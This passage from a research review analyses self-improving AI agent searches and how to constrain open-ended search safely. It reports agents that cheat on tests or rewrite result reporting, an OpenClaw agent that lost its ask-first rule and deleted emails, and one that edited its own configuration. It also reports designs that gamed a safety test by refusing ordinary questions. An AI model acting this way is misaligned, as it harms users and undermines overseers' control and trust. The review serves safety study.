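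The comparison suggests that a search does better when its editor can change, but it doesn't show that the editor kept improving. The starting agent can edit a file only by replacing all of it, which probably becomes more error-prone as the agents' code grows. If the full system found a more precise editing tool early on, that single gain could have raised the share of working children for the rest of the run. Researchers could check whether that share kept rising by comparing it early and late in the search.

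Several other differences could also have contributed. The full system had more working agents to choose from and cost about twice as much to run. Good parent selection also seems to matter. Agents also edited themselves in the version that kept only the latest agent, but only 32.5% of their children worked. Greedy search with self-editing scored 39.7% on SWE-bench, about the same as an archive with a fixed editor.

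Chen and colleagues therefore don't accept this kind of comparison as sufficient evidence of a better improver. In the full system, the editing agent and the agent it edits change together, so a late agent may produce good children just because it starts from better code. A swap test would remove this problem.

Even the full system could improve only part of its own method. Its agents could get better at carrying out a requested change, but not at choosing which change to request, because a separate model, o1, made that choice with the same instructions throughout.

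### Whether evolved agents work elsewhere

If a gain disappears when the language model or the tasks change, later improvements cannot build on it for long. Zhang and colleagues tested their best agents under new conditions:

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
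| SWE-bench | Polyglot | the benchmark's original model | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | the benchmark's original model | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench transferred well to a newer model and to another benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored about 40 points higher than the starting agent, compared with a 30-point gain with the older model used in the search. The starting agent did no better with the newer model than with the older one, probably because its simple tools limited the newer model. On Polyglot, the agent evolved on SWE-bench did nearly as well as the one evolved on Polyglot, which scored 30.7% on the full benchmark.

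The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred poorly. With either Claude model, it solved only about three more of the 225 tasks than the starting agent did, well within sampling error. These results don't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the improvements generalize across models. The search had raised o3-mini's score from 14.2% to 30.7%, about what Claude 3.5 Sonnet already achieved with the starting agent. The search may mostly have made up for weaknesses in o3-mini that the Claude models didn't have.

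Some gains in scaffold design therefore survive a change of model, while a better model makes others unnecessary. Good transfer also shows only that an agent is better at its tasks, not that it is better at improving agents.

### An editable meta agent

Hyperagents makes the whole meta agent editable, including the part that decides what to change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared it with a version that kept the starting meta agent throughout. Over five runs of each, the full system's median score was 0.710 on paper review, compared with 0.0 for the fixed version, and 0.372 on robot rewards, compared with 0.213.

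Hyperagents also reports results for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine whose diagnosis step was rewritten by hand to suit these tasks. It scored 0.590 and 0.348, not significantly below the Hyperagents system. So an editable meta agent could apparently replace the human work of adapting the system to a new field, but it did not clearly do better than that work.

To measure how good a meta agent is at making improvements, they introduced a measure called imp@k. It works as follows:

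1. Choose a meta agent and a starting task agent.
2. Keep the meta agent fixed while it produces up to k new task agents, building on the starting one and its descendants.
3. Pick the new agent that does best on a set of validation tasks.
4. Subtract the starting agent's score on separate test tasks from the new agent's score.

Agents from the searches on paper review and robot rewards were given a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The score is the share of grades that match those of human experts. Each version could produce up to 50 new agents, and the table gives the median of five runs.

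| Taken from the earlier searches | imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

The runs in the "nothing" and "meta agent only" rows start from the same task agent and get the same number of attempts, so comparing them tests the effect of swapping the meta agent. The comparison is good evidence that a search can produce a meta agent that is better at improving other agents, and that this skill can carry over to a new field. Some of the evolved meta agents had learned to record scores across generations and to keep notes on what had worked and why.

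The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The starting task agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, which had also been the problem in paper review. A meta agent that had learned only to check the format could have made much of the gain on mathematics. A better test would begin with a task agent whose answers were already in the right format.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested whether gains accumulate across searches. They ran the full system for 200 iterations on mathematics grading, starting either from the evolved agents or from the original one. Runs that started from the evolved agents reached a median score of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that started from the original agent, a difference that is not statistically significant. If gains compounded strongly, an early lead should have widened, but little of it remained at the end.

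There may have been little room for it to widen. A grader designed by people scored 0.670 on the same test, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that progress gets harder at higher scores. When they gave this grader to an evolved meta agent to improve, its accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601. So the system can build on strong existing work, but this was a single modest gain.

They write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". That seems right, because the mathematics experiment shows one improvement in the improver, and nobody has tested whether the improved version then made a still better one.

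### Putting an evolved agent in charge

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked whether an evolved agent could run a search better than one designed by people. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for tasks such as training a machine-learning model. In the outer loop, which is a greedy search, another agent rewrites the research agent and keeps the new version only if it does better on data that the research agent cannot see.

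In an eight-day run, the search accepted seven of 99 rewrites, which raised the research agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The final agent matched or beat a human-designed one on four benchmarks not used in the search. Srikanth and colleagues work for Weco AI, the company that built the human-designed agent.

But that human-designed agent also ran the outer loop for the whole search, so the run shows a fixed improver making a series of improvements, as in the simplest column of the hypothetical swap test.

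The number of accepted rewrites is also weak evidence of progress. If 100 grades were random draws from the same distribution, about four after the first would set a new record. Srikanth and colleagues' three runs of the search accepted seven, two and four rewrites, an average of 4.3. The results on outside benchmarks are much better evidence that the first run made real gains.

Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they call an ignition test. They used the agent accepted at step 47 to run three new searches of 50 steps, and the human-designed agent to run another three from the same starting point. Final grades averaged 0.780 for the evolved agent's searches and 0.782 for the human-designed agent's. The evolved agent's searches got close to their final grades after about 20 steps and the human-designed agent's after about 40, but the researchers consider the result inconclusive because each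 agent ran only three searches.

The test also leaves out the most useful comparison for judging compounding, which is to have the original research agent run some of the searches. An evolved agent that only matches the human-designed one may still be a much better improver than the original, but without this comparison nobody can tell how much it has improved.

The search over agents was greedy, but the agent it produced doesn't search greedily, which is relevant to the case for archives. The original research agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, while the evolved one divides its attempts among five strategies, such as a cautious one and one that rewrites code aggressively. Srikanth and colleagues did not test this change separately, so it may not explain the agent's improvement.

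### What the frozen model limits

All these searches depend on a language model that they cannot change. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* describes a system in which the same frozen model carries out tasks, rewrites its scaffold and revises its strategy for rewriting it. The system's scores rose by 15 to 39 points on four moderately difficult text games. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports no gain on NLE, which is based on the much harder game NetHack. The model was too weak to play well with any scaffold it wrote, and its failures gave it little information about what to change.

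An earlier system, the Self-Taught Optimizer, takes a program that improves other programs and runs it on its own code. According to *Dalek* (2026), average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. Repeated self-editing can evidently accumulate errors as well as gains.

A scaffold can also add little when the model is already strong. Robeyns and colleagues had SICA improve itself on AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o3-mini alone scored 87% and 79%, but the starting agent built around it averaged 76%. Several rounds of changes made little difference. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the added reasoning steps interrupted the model's own reasoning.

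Scaffolds don't always matter less as models improve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained more from the Darwin Gödel Machine's design than its predecessor did, probably because software repair requires good tools. Mathematics questions mostly require reasoning, which the model can do without help.

*RSI-Env* (2026) describes an environment in which agents can also train their model. In one example, an agent changed its scaffold and raised its score on the question-answering test SimpleQA from 82.0% to 85.0%. The updated agent then trained the model on 48 examples it had written, which raised the score to 88.0%. Each step added 3 points, so the gains accumulated at a constant rate, but two steps are too few to show a trend. In other experiments, gains on the target test sometimes came with losses elsewhere, and stronger improvers did not consistently produce better results.

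People also keep other parts of these systems fixed. In the main Hyperagents experiments, agents couldn't change the benchmarks, the way tests were run or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did this partly for safety and partly to isolate the effect of an editable meta agent. They let agents edit the rule for choosing parents only in a preliminary experiment.

It is also unclear whether searching for better scaffolds is the best use of computation. *Dalek* cites a study in which automated changes to scaffolds did not consistently beat using more computation on each task, given the same budget and feedback. If that holds more widely, some apparent self-improvement is a computation-heavy way of making extra attempts.

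### Feedback loops across AI research

An AI laboratory has more ways to compound its gains than a search over scaffolds does. AI can help write code, produce training data and design experiments, and the laboratory can use the results to build better models. But a laboratory can also speed up by adding researchers and computers, so faster progress alone is not evidence of compounding. In other industries, each advance has tended to require more research effort over time. *From Grind to Grasp* cites work by Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort rose while research productivity fell.

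Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the feedback from AI to AI research. The strength of each feedback loop depends on its elasticities, which measure how much a percentage change in one quantity changes the next. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI raises research output by 8%, which improves AI by another 4%. The elasticities are 0.8 and 0.5, so their product is 0.4. The next round adds 1.6%, and the improvements eventually total about 17%. If the product were above 1, each round would add more than the last.

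In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation using existing data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. This is consistent with the experiments on agents, which show some gains in the ability to make improvements but no sustained acceleration. Better scaffolds could help AI contribute more to research output, but the effect on the whole loop would still depend on how much that extra research improves the next model.

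## Setting constraints on a search for novelty

A search for novelty is useful because it produces designs that nobody foresaw, but this also means nobody can list all its unwanted results beforehand. For example, a rule that stops coding agents from deleting tests doesn't stop an agent from rewriting the program that reports the results. People can limit what the search keeps, what it rewards and what its agents can do while they run. Each limit may also exclude designs that would have led to better ones.

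### Why control is indirect

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that open-ended search is harder to control than search toward a fixed goal. Their argument rests on three premises:

1. The reward is only a guess about what will lead to the desired result. Researchers who want an accurate classifier can reward accuracy, but in an open-ended search they reward something like survival and hope that intelligence follows.
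2. Agents that learn can acquire aims that differ from the reward. Evolution rewarded reproduction, but it produced people with desires of their own, who now use birth control.
3. Small changes early in the search can have large effects later, because designs interact and build on one another.

They compare the experimenter to the regulator of an economy, who sets the incentives but doesn't choose the products.

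One reply is that people can reshape the products afterwards. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and they needed only 30 generations of selection to make foxes tame. Ecoffet and colleagues contrast these cases with failed interventions in nature, such as the release of cane toads in Australia, which did great ecological damage without solving the intended problem. The breeders, however, chose which animals reproduced and kept them enclosed, while nobody could control the toads after their release. An agent search resembles breeding as long as its agents stay in a closed test environment.

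Ecoffet and colleagues also think some departures from the reward are good. Much of what people value, such as justice and creativity, does not directly serve reproduction. But the researchers accept that a very capable agent could pursue a worthless goal, so nobody can count on such departures being good.

The argument applies only partly to the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its reward, a coding score, is close to what its designers want, and its model is frozen, so it cannot learn new aims through training. The premise about small early changes fits the system better, since each agent inherits its ancestors' code. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest measuring this effect by copying a search partway through, continuing the copies with different random seeds and seeing how far the results diverge.

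### Why one safety test is not enough

In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) start from Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. Its novelty condition requires that later designs keep getting harder to predict for an observer who has stopped learning. Sheth and colleagues infer that the results of safety tests on today's designs may not hold for later ones. They add that a fixed reward at least gives people a basis for predicting behavior, and that rules written for early agents may stop working as the agents and their surroundings change. They conclude that safety research has to come before deployment.

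The inference needs a further premise, because a design can be unpredictable without being harmful. A program that composed surprising melodies forever would be open-ended and probably safe. Sheth and colleagues therefore define risk separately, as the harm an observer expects from a design A given what the observer knows at time t:

R_t(A) = E[harm of A | knowledge at time t]

In their formula, a safety certificate fails if R_t is below an acceptable limit for one design and above it for a later one. But both values are based on the observer's knowledge at time t, so the observer already expects the later design to be dangerous. The formula leaves out dangers that nobody foresaw, which matter most to the argument.

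The definition's other condition, learnability, is somewhat reassuring because it implies that repeated testing should help. Sheth and colleagues also call for continuous testing, and say they don't want to restrict open-ended research broadly.

They make a stronger claim, that improving any two of safety, speed and novelty necessarily worsens the third. Their example is OpenClaw, a system of AI agents to which users can add skills. It reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days, and its registry grew to more than 5,400 skills, in which an audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows that growth can outpace safety work, but it doesn't show that this is unavoidable. If a search has a poor safety filter, a more accurate one could block harmful designs and stop rejecting harmless new ones without slowing the search much. The three goals conflict only when no such improvement is left.

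Sheth and colleagues also answer people who expect agents to develop cooperation on their own, arguing that cooperation in a controlled experiment may not last in a longer and less restricted search. They partly accept another objection, that open-ended methods can make AI safer by finding weaknesses in models, but they still see a need to study the methods' own risks.

### How constraints act on an archive

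Researchers have several ways to constrain a search, and they treat a design that breaks a rule differently.

| Constraint | What happens to a design that breaks the rule |
|---|---|
| Minimal criterion | it cannot reproduce |
| Separate population | it reproduces, but competes only with other designs that break the rule |
| Penalty | it competes with a lower score |
| Descriptor that ignores the unwanted behavior | it gets no credit for novelty of that kind, but can still enter the archive |
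| Learned judge | the search rejects it or ranks it lower, if the judge notices |
| Part that the search cannot edit | it cannot remove the limits built into that part |

A minimal criterion can keep novelty search out of unproductive parts of the search space. *Constrained Novelty Search* (Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius) describes a 2010 version in which Lehman and Stanley assigned zero novelty to any solution that failed the criterion. This version did better than ordinary novelty search in mazes without outer walls. POET's limits on difficulty constrain its search for tasks in a similar way.

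A penalty is less strict than a ban. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's parent rule, taking 10 points from an agent that scores 50% would roughly halve its weight. A penalty that is too high works like a ban, and with one that is too low, the search spends much of its time on forbidden designs. Liapis and colleagues point out that in novelty search, a forbidden design can also make a similar, acceptable one look less novel, so it isn't clear which distances the penalty should change.

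Leaving an unwanted behavior out of the descriptor removes one incentive for it. If a grid sorts agents only by length and number of tools, an agent doesn't count as more novel for contacting new websites. It may still contact them if that raises its score.

A learned judge can apply rules that are hard to write as code. Sheth and colleagues suggest using language models to estimate both novelty and risk, but they warn that models of what is interesting, such as the one in OMNI, may not match human values. A search also gives a judge many chances to make a mistake. If four of 80 children break a rule and the judge has a 10% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 34%. If breaking the rule also raises a child's score, the search will tend to build on that child.

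Sheth and colleagues also propose limiting how much successive designs can differ, so that people can keep up with the changes. A limit of 200 lines per edit, for example, would make an agent's code easier to review. But a useful change that needs 300 lines would then take at least two edits, and the half-finished version might score badly. The search would therefore depend more on keeping such versions as stepping stones.

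### What a strict filter can lose

Suppose a search forbids agents from sending requests over the internet. Agent A obeys the rule and scores 30%. Its child B breaks the rule by trying to look up documentation online, and scores 29% because the test environment blocks its requests. B's child C searches documentation stored on the same machine instead. C obeys the rule and scores 44%, the highest in the search.

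Suppose one change turns design A into B, which breaks a rule, and a second change turns B into C, which obeys it. A strict filter deletes B, so the search can reach C only by making both changes to A at once. A separate population for rule-breaking designs keeps B for breeding, although nobody uses B for real work. When B produces C, C moves to the main population.

The benefit of a separate population depends on how hard C is to reach directly. Suppose an edit to A produces B 10% of the time and C 1% of the time, while an edit to B produces C 10% of the time. With the filter, the search needs 100 turns on average and has a 55% chance of finding C within 80. With a separate population that gets half the turns once B exists, it needs about 26 turns on average and has a 98% chance of finding C within 80. If the model is given the rule and an edit to A then produces C 5% of the time, the averages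 are 20 and 16 turns, so the filter slows the search only slightly. If no forbidden design leads to a useful allowed one, the search wastes half its turns on the separate population.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each parent edits its own code, so using B as a parent would also mean running it. The search could avoid this by assigning the edits to an agent that obeys the rule.

### Two populations in a search for game maps

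Liapis and colleagues tested the idea on maps for strategy games. A map is playable only if paths connect every base to all the other bases and resources. Their method works as follows:

1. It keeps playable and unplayable maps in separate populations.
2. In the playable population, it rewards maps that look unlike earlier ones.
3. In the unplayable population, it rewards maps with fewer blocked connections. Another version rewards novelty here too.
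4. It moves each new map to the population where it belongs.

The largest maps were the hardest because only 10 in a million random ones were playable. The table shows the results for these maps when each new map combined two parents. Variety is the average share of tiles that differ between two playable maps at the end of a run.

| Method | Runs that found a playable map (of 50) | Variety |
|---|---|---|
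| Novelty search without constraints | 34 | 0.000 |
| Strict filter | 7 | 0.176 |
| Two populations, fewer blocked connections | 50 | 0.361 |
| Two populations, novelty in both | 30 | 0.293 |

The strict filter did worst at finding a playable map because it searched at random until it found one. Novelty search without constraints often found one but soon lost it, because it did not favor playable maps over unplayable ones.

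The filter did much better when each new map came from changing a single parent. It then found a playable map in all 50 runs, and on medium-sized maps its variety was 0.567, almost the same as the 0.577 for two populations with fewer blocked connections. An agent search usually resembles this case, because most systems change one parent at a time. It also starts with a working agent, which a filtered search can build on. The map results therefore suggest that a filter may hinder an agent search less than the worst results imply.

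The most successful method also needs a measure of how close a design is to obeying the rule. Researchers can easily count forbidden internet requests or blocked connections, but they have nothing obvious to count for a rule such as "do not mislead the user".

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change

Besides setting fixed rules for keeping agents and choosing parents, Zhang and colleagues ran agents in isolated environments with time limits and limited network access, where the agents could not modify the host computer. The archive recorded the code changes, people monitored them, and nobody used the evolved agents in real software projects.

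The system's admission rule, that a child must still be able to edit code, is a minimal criterion. It doesn't check whether an agent behaves well, so an agent that cheated on its tests would pass. The rule also discards some designs that another agent might be able to repair. Weng and colleagues found that agents could fix planted bugs within a few turns, so a separate population of broken agents might be worth trying.

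Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if the benchmark omits properties such as safety, self-improvement could make the resulting faults worse over generations. They suggest including a component that agents cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system. Robeyns and colleagues propose that each agent pass safety tests before it becomes the next meta agent. Their main safeguard is that people can observe everything the system does, but they consider this clearly inadequate if a system also changes its model's weights.

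Sheth and colleagues describe two incidents in which rules were stored where an agent could lose or alter them. An OpenClaw agent had instructions to ask before acting, but it lost them when it shortened its working memory, and it began deleting a user's emails. Another reportedly scheduled a nightly task that added instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behavior only two weeks later. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a system that avoids this problem by keeping all its safeguards outside the code that agents can edit. The safeguards include a check that rejects edits to anything outside that code and a scan for agents that cheat on their tests.

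### Safety as a second objective

A search can also reward safety directly, as Rosser and Foerster did with AgentBreeder, their search over teams of model copies. They measured safety by giving each design prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and having a language model judge the replies against a list of principles. Within each group of similar designs, the search chose parents from the Pareto front, the designs that no other design beats on one score without doing worse on the other.

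They ran the search once with each of three capability tests, producing ten new designs per generation for 20 generations. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The table shows the designs with the best overall results on new questions.

| Capability test | Capability, best starting design | Capability, evolved design | Safety, evolved design | Helpfulness, evolved design |
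|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 78.0 | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU | 81.6 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA | 32.4 | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

The safest starting design scored 40.8 on safety, so the gains were about 45, 44 and 8 points. Rosser and Foerster report these gains as an average increase of 79.4% and say that capability stayed the same or rose. But this design's capability score on DROP was 16 points below that of the best starting design, and its capability gains on the other two tests are within sampling error. The 21.0% gain they report on GPQA came from a different design, which scored only 57.6 on helpfulness, while every starting design scored at least 85.

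Rosser and Foerster found that designs could game the safety test by refusing to answer questions outside their field. One design reached 95.2 on safety, but its helpfulness fell to 49.6. They excluded such designs when choosing the best ones, which was possible only because they had also measured helpfulness. A search could exploit other gaps in the tests that nobody has thought to check for.

In a "red" experiment, the search rewarded capability and harmful answers. After ten generations, its most harmful design gave harmful answers to 81.6% of the prompts, compared with 76.8% for the most harmful starting design. This 4.8-point difference is within sampling error and much smaller than the largest safety gains, so it is weak evidence for Rosser and Foerster's conclusion that unsafe designs are easier to find. The search also produced a design that scored 75.0 on DROP and gave harmful answers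 to only 26.0% of the prompts.

The safety scores may also be less reliable than their error margins suggest. One starting design, which assigns roles to the model copies, scored 18.0 on safety in the main experiment. In the red experiment, it gave harmful answers to 46.4% of the same kind of prompts, which implies a safety score of about 54.

A search that rewards safety without requiring it can rank a less safe design above a safer one. The DROP run also produced a design that scored 79.0 on capability and 46.4 on safety. If a point of capability were worth more than 2.3 points of safety, this design would rank above the one that scored 62.0 and 86.0, but a minimum safety score of 80 would exclude it. *Harmony Harness* (2026) favors making safety an objective and keeping designs with different balances of safety and function. This preserves more possible stepping stones, but the search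 continues to build on some unsafe designs, and people still have to decide which design is safe enough to use.

### Safe results and safe searches

A search can end with a safe design and still do harm along the way, because it has to run each candidate to score it. If one child in 50 tries to delete files outside its workspace, a search with 80 children has an 80% chance of running at least one that does. Penalties, separate populations, AgentBreeder's safety objective and filters that rely on test results can act only after the attempt. Isolation and network limits can block the attempt, and a check of the code may catch the dangerous behavior before the agent runs.

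Ecoffet and colleagues use the term "selective discovery" for the problem of finding good designs without ever testing catastrophic ones. They suggest studying it with MAP-Elites by marking some cells as wanted and others as unwanted. The search would have to find high-scoring solutions for the wanted cells without ever finding them for the unwanted ones. In a simpler version, novelty search would try to find as many new robot behaviors as possible without testing any that make the robot crash into a wall.

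To avoid running unsafe designs, the search has to predict what a design will do before running it, and such predictions are likely to be least reliable for the most novel designs. Sheth and colleagues suggest staying close to behavior already known to be safe, which makes prediction easier but limits how far each step can go. An isolated test environment allows larger steps, but its results may not carry over to real use. For example, testing an agent without internet access does not show what it would do with access.
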